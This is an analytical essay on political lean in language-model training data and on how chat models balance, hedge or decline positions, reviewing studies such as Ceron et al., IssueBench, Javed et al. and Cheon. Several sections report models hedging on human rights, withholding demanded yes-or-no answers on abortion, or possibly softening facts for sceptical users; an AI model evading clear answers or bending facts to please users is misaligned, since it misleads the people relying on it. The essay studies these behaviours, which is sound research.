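Outsiders can sometimes show that a closed model has seen a particular text. The Alliance's analysts gave GPT-4 the first five words of a standard notice that *The New York Times* prints about letters to the editor, and it produced the next 16. They also removed names from sentences in news articles and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. It succeeded 16 percent more often with sentences published before its training ended than with later ones, but it could have learned some of those names from an encyclopedia or another paper's account of the same events. A model can also easily memorise a notice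 printed under thousands of articles, even if news is a small part of its training data, so neither test can distinguish a model trained on 2 percent news from one trained on 20 percent.

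## Which way the news in the corpora leans

Two corpora with the same share of news can contain very different news, depending on which outlets it came from. To find its political leaning, researchers either look up ratings of the outlets or classify the individual documents. Looking up ratings is easier because several organisations have already sorted thousands of news sites into left, centre and right.

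### How raters place an outlet

AllSides, the company that certifies newsrooms for balance, has rated more than 2,400 sources, mostly on their online writing, according to AllSides' *Media Bias*. Panelists from across the political spectrum score each outlet from −6 to +6, and AllSides takes a weighted average. It also runs blind surveys of ordinary Americans and reconsiders a rating when readers dispute it. When a CJR reporter joined an editorial meeting, AllSides employees introduced themselves by where they lived and which way they leaned politically. The editor in chief told the reporter that he and many readers find the rating system "too confined to the left/right binary".

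Media Bias/Fact Check, which Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, rates each site separately for political bias and factual reporting. In 2019 it had a volunteer staff and was funded by advertising and donations, according to a table of raters called *Media Bias Assessors*. The University of North Carolina project that produced PIEGraph's *Methods and Data* received a list of about 3,700 sources from Media Bias/Fact Check. A third rater, Ad Fontes Media, scores individual articles and shows, then combines those scores into a weighted composite for each outlet, according to its *Certified Reliable News Sources*.

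Researchers also infer an outlet's lean from the people who share its stories. In the simplest version,

audience score = (R − D) / (R + D),

where R and D are the numbers of Republicans and Democrats who shared the outlet's links. If 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans share links to the *Millbrook Gazette*, it scores −0.6. Nobody has to read the *Gazette* to work this out, so the method is cheap, but it measures the readers and not the text. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Curation Bubbles*, point out that if Republicans avoid *The New York Times* because of its reputation, its score will be on the left whatever it prints. A score near zero doesn't make an outlet neutral either. RT, the Russian state outlet, scores near zero, presumably because its politics don't match those of either American party.

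The methods mostly rank outlets in the same order. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, hired two experts to rate 3,759 articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). They used most of those ratings to train a language model, which then scored about a million political articles from 2019 by roughly 100 of the most visited American outlets. The outlets' average scores correlated at 0.87 with an established score from Facebook. For 512 articles that Ad Fontes had also rated, the model's scores correlated at 0.83 with Ad Fontes's ratings.

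A high correlation shows that two raters put outlets in a similar order, but they may still disagree on where the centre is. If one rater placed every outlet two points further left than another did, the correlation would still be perfect, but many more outlets would count as left-leaning. Braghieri and colleagues found that their model's centre nearly matched that of Ad Fontes, as the articles it scored at zero had an average Ad Fontes rating of −0.04. Their two experts both described themselves as weakly liberal, while Ad Fontes has one person from the left, one from the centre and one from the right rate each article. The shared centre was that of American party politics in 2019, and a Canadian or a Norwegian might put it elsewhere.

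### One outlet, many kinds of article

Even an accurate rating of an outlet's slant is a poor guide to the slant of any one article. Braghieri and colleagues found that, after adjusting for disagreement between the experts, only 30 percent of the variation in slant was between outlets and the other 70 percent was among articles from the same outlet. The average Fox News article was 0.88 points to the right of the average *New York Times* article, but at least half of the articles in each outlet were neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet's average.

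Much of this variation probably comes from the separation of news and opinion that Tuchman described. Opinion pieces made up 22 percent of the articles. Of these, 43 percent scored at least 2 points from the centre in either direction, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Opinion pieces were therefore the great majority of strongly slanted articles:

(0.22 × 0.43) / (0.22 × 0.43 + 0.78 × 0.02) ≈ 0.86.

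Articles on national news were also more likely to be that far from the centre (about 17 percent) than those on local or international news (roughly 3 percent).

*The Wall Street Journal* is an example of an outlet whose average audience score describes few of its articles. In data that Green and colleagues collected from Twitter, the paper scored −0.34, close to the average of −0.39 for all the political links they studied. But its ten stories with the most Republican audiences were largely conservative opinion pieces, while the ten with the most Democratic audiences were all ordinary reporting on events good for Democrats or bad for Republicans. Green and colleagues also asked people to judge which party's supporters would like each of 1,000 stories. These judgements correlated at 0.75 with the stories' audience scores and at 0.55 with the outlets' scores. The second figure is probably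 lower than it would be for typical stories, because the researchers oversampled stories whose audience differed from the outlet's.

Many datasets for training classifiers of political lean give every article its outlet's rating. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, defend this by citing an earlier study in which articles with their own labels differed from the outlet's rating only 3.11 percent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent figure. Braghieri's experts saw only the title and text, while the people who labelled articles in the earlier study may have known which outlet had published them, which could explain the difference.

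Volf and Simko also give a reason to distrust copied labels. One of their datasets contained news articles from Common Crawl, each labelled left, centre or right according to its outlet. A program that reliably detected political texts in their other datasets classified only 33 percent of these articles as political. When they checked the rest, they found that most were indeed not about politics, so the dataset had given a political lean to many nonpolitical articles.

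### Counting slanted documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues classified the documents themselves in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They chose three open models whose training data do not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. OLMo 3's developers pretrained it on Dolma 3 and, for the last tenth of the computation, on Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more carefully filtered. Falcon2's developers used RefinedWeb, and Pythia's used the Pile. For OLMo 3, the researchers could also examine two post-training datasets, one of example answers and one of preferences between answers.

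They left out the parts devoted to code and mathematics and sampled the rest by reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of being chosen. They drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other sets, then discarded those that weren't in English.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If one model's label was left or right and the other's was neutral, the document counted as slanted. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's was used. The models' instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary, agreement with party positions, and what the document emphasised or left out, with left and right defined by the Democratic and Republican parties. Some of the vocabulary examples were odd. "Death tax" was listed as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is the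 tax's legal name.

The table gives the results.

| Data | Stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.28 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preferences | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

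Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, but slanted documents of either kind were rare. They averaged 5.4 percent of the pretraining samples and included blogs, campaign pages and forum posts as well as news.

The ratios may be too low because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 2,923 news articles that Braghieri's experts had labelled. It found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, proportions known as its recall. If a corpus had 1,000 articles of each kind, the classifier would find 590 on the left and 750 on the right, and the corpus would seem to lean right. Correcting for this raises the ratio for Dolma 3:

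1.77 × (0.75 / 0.59) ≈ 2.25.

They also tested it on documents from Dolma, where recall was 0.81 for the left and 0.89 for the right. With those figures, the corrected ratio is about 1.94. Neither correction allows for neutral documents that the classifier wrongly labelled as slanted. Even a low rate of such errors could matter, because more than nine in ten documents in the samples were neutral. The Dolma test included no neutral documents, so it couldn't measure that rate.

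The high ratios in the post-training data come mostly from a shortage of right-leaning documents. Compared with Dolma 3, the example answers have about 40 percent fewer left-leaning documents but over 80 percent fewer right-leaning ones. The left-leaning label may also cover different material in this data, such as chatbot replies that decline to stereotype someone. One of the most common topics among the data's slanted documents has "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respect" among its typical words.

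### Why left-leaning outlets supply more text

To check their results, Ceron and colleagues also counted documents by outlet. They took the 94 outlets in Braghieri's labelled articles and called an outlet left-leaning if the experts had rated more of its articles left than right. Otherwise they called it right-leaning. This gave 74 outlets on the left and 20 on the right. In RefinedWeb, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34 percent of the documents and right-leaning outlets 0.22 percent, or about six times as much from the left:

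1.34 / 0.22 ≈ 6.1.

But there were also 3.7 times as many left-leaning outlets. The amount per outlet differed much less:

(1.34 / 74) / (0.22 / 20) ≈ 1.6.

The average left-leaning outlet therefore supplied about 1.6 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one. In Dolma 3 the ratio was about 1.5, and in Dolmino 3 the two were nearly equal. Most of the sixfold difference arises because more outlets count as left-leaning than right-leaning.

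That number depends on a crude rule that ignores the 60 percent of articles the experts rated neutral. The average outlet had about 47 rated articles, of which 28 would be neutral at that rate. If ten of the remainder leaned left and nine leaned right, every document from that outlet counted as left-leaning, including those that had nothing to do with politics. Because there was no category for outlets in the centre, the rule put a mostly neutral outlet like this one in the same group as the most partisan sites on the left.

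The appendix is also unclear about which documents went into the percentages. It explains that the researchers kept only documents the classifier had labelled left or right, but then describes the shares as shares of all documents, including neutral ones. The denominator seems to be the whole sample, since the appendix calls 1.34 percent a share of RefinedWeb. The doubt is about whether neutral articles from these outlets were also in the numerator. If they were not, 94 outlets supplied more than a third of all the slanted documents in RefinedWeb:

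(1.34 + 0.22) / (3.13 + 1.38) ≈ 0.35.

That seems high, given how little of C4 even *The Guardian* supplied. The percentages more likely include everything from the outlets. If they don't, the check that the appendix calls "classifier-free" does depend on the classifier, and its agreement with the main results is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

The lean is still real. Of Braghieri's million articles, 37 percent scored zero and three-quarters of the rest were left of centre. Most of the left-leaning articles leaned only a little, however. Only 5 percent of all articles scored −2 or below, on the left, while 6 percent scored 2 or above, on the right. The direction of the lean a researcher finds in American news therefore depends on whether they count every article that leans or only the strongly partisan ones.

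### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then asked whether models share the political views of their training data. For the data, another classifier judged whether each document supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as a larger welfare state, tighter limits on migration, and tougher policing. The score for each was

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

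In the Pile, for example, 2,697 documents supported "liberal society", meaning civil rights and protections for minorities, and 887 opposed it, which gives 0.51.

To test the models, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They presented each statement in six wordings, each with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement. Scores for each kind of policy ranged from −1, for a model that always opposed it, to 1, for a model that always supported it.

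The models' scores and those of their data had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 and was already above 0.9 in the base model. It was 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

These correlations are high, but each is based on eight points. For Falcon2, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues also helps make the correlations high. The left usually supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four. Suppose a corpus scores 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the others, while a model scores 0.9 and −0.9. Their correlation is 1, although they have only a left lean in common.

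A more serious problem is that the corpora are so similar. The pretraining corpora had an average correlation with one another of 0.96, so a model's views will match a corpus it has never seen almost as well as its own. For Falcon2 this follows from the published numbers. Its correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, and RefinedWeb's correlation with Dolma 3 is 0.956. The correlation between Falcon2 and Dolma 3 must therefore be at least

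0.88 × 0.956 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.956²)) ≈ 0.70,

and could be as high as 0.98. Yet Falcon2's developers did not train it on Dolma 3. The correlations are what one would expect if models absorb the politics of their corpora, but they can't connect a particular model to a particular corpus, still less to the news in it.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that a corpus's political content affects a model's answers. To show this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on corpora with different political content and compare the answers. OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia differ in size, age and many other respects, as well as in their data.

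### Which outlets block the crawlers

The political mix of future corpora also depends on which publishers allow crawlers. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected the files that specify which parts of a website crawlers may visit. Among 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, 34.2 percent blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for gathering training text. The share was 58.0 percent for neutral outlets, 19.6 percent for left-leaning ones and 4.1 percent for right-leaning ones. It was 55.4 percent for outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4 percent for those rated mixed and 3.7 percent for those rated low.

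Differences this large could change a corpus considerably. Imagine that neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each offer 100 articles, and that the crawler obeys every block. It collects 42 neutral articles, about 80 from the left and 96 from the right. The neutral share drops from a third to under a fifth:

42 / (42 + 80.4 + 95.9) ≈ 0.19.

The left, which started level with the right, would now be somewhat behind. Real outlets differ in size, and some block crawlers selectively. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block others, so companies that crawl the same web may collect different newspapers.

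The gap between left and right depends on who does the rating. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti repeated the analysis with audience scores for about 15,200 websites that people had shared on Twitter. They found that 18.5 percent of sites with scores between −0.5 and 0.5 blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3 percent of those further left and 7.0 percent of those further right. Sites in the middle still blocked it most often, but the gap between left and right nearly disappeared.

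Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call sites beyond 0.5 on either side "hyperpartisan", a strong word for a score that measures a site's audience. *The New York Times* scored −0.59 in the Twitter data that Green and colleagues used, which is far enough from zero to count as hyperpartisan. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for pairs of words that appeared together unusually often in sentences from hyperpartisan sites. On the left these included "student" and "Yale", and "grants" and "NIH", the American agency that funds medical research. On the right they included "Jesus" and "God". Some of the text labelled hyperpartisan evidently came from universities and religious organisations, whose pages one party's supporters happen to share more.

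The researchers compared FineWeb text from 2020 and 2025 to see whether training data had already changed. The share from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. The share from hyperpartisan outlets rose from 19.3 to 24.8 percent on the right and from 18.9 to 22.4 percent on the left. The researchers don't say what these percentages are of, and the figures can't all have the same base.

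The figures for factual ratings are probably shares of all FineWeb text, and those for hyperpartisan outlets are probably shares of text from outlets with a political rating. If the hyperpartisan figures were shares of all FineWeb text, hyperpartisan outlets would have supplied 47 percent of it in 2025. That is hardly possible, because news of every kind was only about 9 percent of the comparable corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied. If the factual-rating figures were shares of text from rated outlets, those with high ratings would have supplied less than half a percent of it. That is hardly possible either, because more than half of the outlets must have had high ratings, assuming that every outlet fell into one of the three rating groups. Overall, 34.2 percent of outlets blocked GPTBot, and the rate was 55.4 percent among those with high ratings but only 8.4 and 3.7 percent in the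 other two groups.

The direction of each change may still be right, but it is unclear which side gained more. The right gained more in these figures, but in their discussion Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give increases of 54.6 percent for the left and 43.5 percent for the right, comparing the periods before and after 2023. They decline to claim that blocking caused the changes, which could also reflect outlets opening and closing or Common Crawl changing which pages it visits.

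In the FineWeb comparison, the two sides were nearly equal in 2020, at 18.9 and 19.3 percent, whatever total the percentages are based on. Ceron and colleagues found about six times as many documents from left-leaning outlets as from right-leaning ones in RefinedWeb. The results may be compatible, because Ceron and colleagues counted outlets with even a slight lean, while the FineWeb comparison counted only those at the extremes. Braghieri's articles were also close to evenly divided at the extremes.

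### What the neutral category hides

The documents that all these studies set aside are the most important ones for judging whether models learn to report moral views instead of taking them. Ceron and colleagues labelled about 95 percent of their pretraining samples neutral. Their instructions describe a neutral document as one that "presents balanced coverage without clear partisan lean", and tell the classifier to check whether a document acknowledges other perspectives. The neutral label should therefore cover both a report that quotes a minister and her critics and a recipe with no political content.

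The researchers deliberately put political texts without a lean in the same category as non-political texts, because they wanted to study slanted documents and because even experts struggle to tell these two kinds of text apart. To see what this neutral category contained, they sorted 30,000 neutral documents from the six datasets by topic. The largest groups included casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. A group about government and elections had 658 documents, or 2.2 percent, which equals the right-leaning share of Dolma 3. But the topic isn't enough to tell whether a document quotes two sides, lists election results or explains how a parliament works.

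Restricting the count to political articles helps only a little. The million articles in Braghieri and colleagues' study were all about politics and public affairs, and 37 percent of them scored zero. The researchers warn that by "moderate" they do not mean unbiased or objective. A report that attributes one view to each party can score zero, and so can a column that argues passionately for a compromise between them.

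Volf and Simko come closer to what is needed by asking whether a text is political before asking which way it leans. They define a political text by its topic, though they would have preferred to ask whether it expresses a political opinion, which would require much more detailed labels. To measure balancing, coders, or a program trained on their work, would need to produce such labels, recording whether each moral judgement in a document was in the writer's own voice or attributed to someone, much as the Harvard students did for "torture".

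The left-to-right ratio alone can't distinguish corpora that would teach a model very different habits. Suppose one corpus has a hundred columns that call the Millbrook policy cruel and a hundred that call it necessary, while another has two hundred reports that quote both views. A political-lean classifier would label the first corpus evenly split and the second neutral, so neither would seem to favour a side. But a model trained on the first would mostly learn to write "The policy is cruel" or "The policy is necessary", while one trained on the second would mostly learn to write "Critics called the policy cruel; the minister called it necessary".

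## Whether models balance views where a position is called for

A chat model that is asked whether it is cruel to close the Millbrook shelter in February can avoid answering yes or no in several ways:

- It can decline to take a position: "That depends on your values, and only you can decide."
- It can set out several sides: "Closing it would free money for permanent homes, but people would sleep outside in the cold."
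- It can attribute a judgement to someone else: "Charities have called the closure cruel."

Setting out several sides and attributing views to the people who hold them are easy to confuse, because news reports often do both in the same sentence. But a model can set out both sides of a dispute over a closure and then conclude that the closure is cruel, as columnists do, and it can attribute a judgement without mentioning anyone who disagrees. Most tests of models measure whether a model declines to answer or sets out several sides, sometimes counting both as one category, and don't measure attribution.

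### Political questions

On most political questions, a newspaper would want both sides. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026), a reporter at *The Washington Post*, tested whether models give both. He asked six models questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble what people might ask a chatbot, and marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

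The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, did so in half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 7 percent and gave both sides in the other 93 percent. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 answers and Gemini in two, and a single answer changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

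Schaul told the models to write no more than 30 words and not to use the first person. That is enough room for two sides: "Critics call the closure cruel because people will sleep outside; the minister calls it necessary because the money could build permanent homes" takes 22 words, and Gemini gave a similar two-sided answer nearly every time. But in such a short answer, adding the other side leaves less room for reasons supporting the first, so a model that gives only one side in 30 words might include both in 300. Anthropic objected that Claude generally has more space for context. The ban on the first person also rules out "I don't take sides on this", so the test is a poor guide to how often models would decline to take a position.

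OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers, possibly because Schaul used the interface for programmers, which usually leaves out the instructions that companies give their own chatbots. Chance is a less likely explanation, because he asked every question five times and the proportions stayed fairly stable.

GPT-5.5's answers do not read like balanced news reports. It called for overturning *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, while Gemini and Claude presented opposing views. An editor would probably have preferred Gemini's answers to most of the questions. One exception is the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the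 American economy. The United Nations Charter forbids wars of conquest, so this question calls for a position much more clearly than one about tax rates. The Decoder objects to the scoring on similar grounds, because some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and a model that always supplied them would treat facts and basic rights as matters of opinion.

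Many people ask chatbots to write something for them rather than to answer a question. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from real user requests. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and kept the original spelling mistakes. For their main results, they combined every issue with 1,000 of the templates and collected five texts per request from each of eight models available in late 2024. Another model sorted the texts into five classes, from "only pro" to "only con", with neutral or ambivalent texts in the middle and a separate class for refusals.

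Every model had a clear default stance on at least 70 percent of the issues. This sounds as if models take sides on 70 percent of issues, but a stance here means only that at least half of a model's texts fell into the same class, and neutral is one of the classes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 issues, and on 69 of those it was neutral. Across the eight models, the default was

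- for or against on 91 to 111 issues, or 43 to 52 percent;
- neutral or ambivalent on 55 to 76 issues, or 26 to 36 percent.

Only one model refused by default, and only on one issue. When models leaned to one side, they often still mentioned another. GPT-4o-mini leaned for or against on 111 issues. On 75 of these, its usual text was "mostly" on one side, meaning it briefly mentioned the other.

GPT-4o-mini wrote most negatively about issues such as domestic violence, racism and the Holocaust. It was most neutral about the ethics of abortion and the societal impact of AI, among others, and most positive about issues such as cutting carbon emissions, gender-inclusive language and helping the homeless. The names of the issues probably account for some of this. A blog about "the ethics of abortion" would naturally survey the arguments, while one about "helping the homeless" would naturally approve,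 and the model might have been less enthusiastic about "paying for night shelters". But the names can't explain everything, since the models wrote against the death penalty far more often than for it when the issue was its ethics, although Democratic voters were almost evenly divided.

Röttger and colleagues also told the models which side to take, by asking for texts about "capitalism being good", for example, so a position was clearly called for. GPT-4o-mini usually complied, but on 77 issues its typical text for the favourable side also mentioned drawbacks, and on 86 its typical text for the unfavourable side mentioned benefits. These numbers are less certain than the others, because the classifier's most common mistake was to confuse "only" with "mostly". A brief mention of the other side can also make a text more persuasive, for example by answering an objection before an opponent raises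 it.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used a similar method before the Swedish election of September 2026 to compare six newer models with the eight parties in Sweden's parliament. The researchers gave the models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues, such as whether to nationalise schools, and classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral. The models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok was the exception, deviating on migration, crime and gender.

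A model can end up in the political middle without ever mentioning a second view, by taking the left's side on half of the issues and the right's side on the other half. For GPT, however, Chalmers University of Technology reports that most of the texts were themselves neutral and balanced.

In Schaul's test, by contrast, GPT was the most one-sided model. The difference might come from the version of the model, the country, the length of the texts or the kind of request. A researcher would have to run one version of GPT on both sets of prompts to find out which. Either kind of test is therefore weak evidence about how GPT behaves in general.

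### Human rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives an editor or a model a better reason to take a position than a poll or a party programme does. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) tested whether models endorse the declaration's rights for everyone. The researchers, mostly from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned articles 3 to 21 into 23 questions, such as "Should people from Chad have the right to own property?" They asked each question about people from 194 countries and 11 stateless groups, including Kurds and Rohingya. That makes 205 identities, but the total of 4,738 answers per model is 23 × 206, so they seem to have included one more.

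The researchers counted an answer as hedging if it mentioned an opposing perspective, whether it gave that perspective equal weight, played it down or only hinted at it. This is broader than the usual meaning of hedging, because a firm yes could still count if it mentioned that some governments disagree. They did not count answers that brought up an opposing view only to refute it, or that described how well a country protects the right in practice. They separately recorded whether the answer meant yes and whether it contained the word "yes".

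The table gives the share of identities for which each model did these things at least once in 23 questions.

| Model | Hedged | Did not affirm the right | Did not use the word "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 27.7% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% | 24.8% |
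| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 18.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to mention an opposing view and among the most likely to answer yes. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged least, but failed to affirm a right for twice as many identities as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Which model looks more evasive therefore depends on whether evasion means mentioning an opposing view or declining to take a position.

The figure of 28.6 percent is also easy to mistake for the share of answers in which Gemini hedged. It corresponds to 59 of 206 identities. If Gemini had hedged once for each, the share of answers would be

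59 / 4,738 ≈ 1.2 percent.

The true share is somewhat higher, because Gemini hedged several times for some identities. An appendix lists the ten identities with the most hedged answers, from Cuba and Singapore with six each to Australia with two, for a total of 41. The other 49 identities must have had one or two each, so Gemini hedged in 90 to 139 answers, or about 2 to 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in six of 4,738 answers.

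With 23 chances per identity, even a rare habit will show up for many identities. If a model hedged at random in 2 percent of its answers, the share of identities with at least one hedge would be

1 − 0.98²³ ≈ 0.37.

Gemini's 28.6 percent is lower than that because its hedges were concentrated on particular peoples. It averaged about one hedge for every two identities, so six hedges for both Cuba and Singapore would be very unlikely by chance. Javed and colleagues found that hedging depended significantly on identity in four of the seven models. Their test is unreliable for a model with only six hedges, but the conclusion looks safe for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

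The counts depend on how the researchers combined the ratings from two models. They counted an answer as hedging only if both raters labeled it that way. The raters agreed on 98.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's answers but disagreed on about 71, compared with six that both labeled as hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they disagreed on about 152. Counting every disputed answer as hedging would raise Claude's rate to 1.6 percent and Gemini's to between 5 and 6 percent. Gemini would still hedge more often, and both would still endorse the right without hedging in the great majority of their answers.

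No model hedged on freedom from slavery or torture. Models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and they most often failed to give a clear yes on the right to return to one's country. They also hedged or withheld a clear yes relatively often on property, protest and displacement. One answer about return was structured like a news report. It cited international law and gave arguments in favour, then added an "Arguments Against" section in which the country's authorities appealed to national security.

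Javed and colleagues conclude that models rank some human rights above others, as governments do. Some of the difference may come from ambiguity in the questions. "Should people from Australia have the right to take part in elections?" leaves unclear whose elections are meant. The question about whether a people may "defend themselves" comes from article 11, which concerns criminal trials, but a reader would probably think of war if it were asked about Israelis or Palestinians. A model that brings in a second view there may be answering a different, more disputed question. The researchers tried to filter out such misunderstandings but couldn't remove the ambiguity from the questions.

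The lack of hedging on torture is also less informative than it seems, because the question was whether a people should be free from torture, and hardly anybody says no. American newspapers accepted that principle even while they avoided calling waterboarding torture. None of the 23 questions is about a disputed practice like waterboarding.

Models became less definite when the researchers began each question with "Given their history". Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 52.9 percent of identities, up from 28.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to affirm a right at least once for 44.1 percent, up from 4.9 percent. Some of Claude's answers may have objected to the idea that a people's history could affect their rights, which would be a firmer position than a plain yes. Asking whether a people should be *denied* a right reduced Gemini's figure to 10.2 percent but doubled GPT-4.1's to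 21.8 percent.

### Sceptical users and settled science

A model might give false balance on settled science to please a user who doubts the consensus. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested this by asking three small open models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral) about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Some questions were about established facts, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon varied how sceptical the user sounded, collected 135,000 answers, and counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented the sides as comparable.

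None of the models shifted to false balance in a single exchange. Llama became more assertive on climate change when the user was strongly sceptical. Its rate of phrases asserting the consensus nearly tripled, while its hedging and false-balance phrases did not increase significantly. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more often but in a softer tone. Mistral hardly changed, but Cheon could not reliably find signs of the user's scepticism in the model's internal activity, so its answers may have stayed much the same only because it did not detect the scepticism.

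Counting phrases is a crude measure of a position, since a model can repeat "scientists agree" without explaining anything. Cheon therefore had a judge compare pairs of Llama's answers to the same question. The judge found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This supports the result, but the change in Llama's answers was evidently smaller than the tripling suggests.

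Longer conversations were less reassuring. Over five turns of growing climate scepticism, Llama's average assertiveness score barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score on established facts fell by 0.38 while its score on correcting myths rose by 0.50. On vaccines, Llama's corrections of myths weakened slightly even within one turn. A model can become vaguer about a fact without giving the myth equal space, so weaker assertion is not necessarily false balance. The models Cheon tested date from 2024 and are far smaller than the ones most people use now, which may behave differently.

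In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) asked six models about ten topics, including geometry, gravity, climate change and abortion. Each prompt stated the user's belief and ended with a question and an instruction to answer "Yes or No" with a brief explanation. In half the prompts, the user also asked for reasons that supported or challenged the belief. The researchers classified an answer as "balanced reasoning" if it was neither yes nor no, so the category combines refusals, hedging and qualified answers.

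Answers that avoided yes or no were rare, as expected when the prompt forbids them. Their rate was mostly zero across topics and conditions and reached at most 11 percent. They clustered on abortion and equal rights for LGBT people. On abortion, the models avoided yes or no in 2.7 percent of answers when the user had asked for support or a challenge, and in 9.6 percent otherwise.

Pooling the models makes the habit look weaker than it was in the models that had it. The 9.6 percent is 46 of 480 answers. The three open models never avoided yes or no, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about once across all ten topics when the user gave no such instruction. Nearly all of the 46 must therefore have come from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, which gave 160 of the answers between them:

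45 / 160 ≈ 28 percent.

These two models declined to give a yes-or-no answer about abortion more than a quarter of the time, even though the user had demanded one.

They may still have had a position. The questions asked whether abortion is "totally justified" or "totally unjustified", and someone who thinks it permissible in most cases but not all could not say yes to either. The question on LGBT rights was whether LGBT people should or should not have equal rights in all areas of life, which leaves less room for a middle view. Adas and colleagues write that the balanced answers on these two topics "generally favor political correctness", so some may have taken a side without using the required word.

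### The language of the prompt

Nearly all of this testing was in English. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same requests in 16 languages, on 14 topics such as immigration, gender and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour, ten against and ten that were meant to be neutral. They trained a program to distinguish the favourable passages from the unfavourable ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). They call the average of these scores the neutral point. If a model's neutral point for immigration in Thai is 0.4, its neutral passages are, on average, more like the ones it wrote in favour of immigration than the ones it wrote against.

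The neutral point depended much more on the language than on the model. Of the systematic variation, 62 percent involved language and 12 percent involved the model. But systematic variation was only 12 percent of the total, so language accounted for roughly

0.62 × 0.12 ≈ 7 percent

of all the variation between passages. The other 88 percent was among passages from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and it mostly reflected how the researchers had worded the request. No language leaned the same way on every topic, either. The result also depends on one set of translations, and a different Thai word for "regarding" might have moved the Thai scores.

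The neutral point measures which way a passage leans, not how strong a position it contains. A passage that presents both sides in full and one that has no substance could both score zero. The study therefore shows that the position a model treats as the middle shifts with the language, but not that the model balances views more in some languages than in others.

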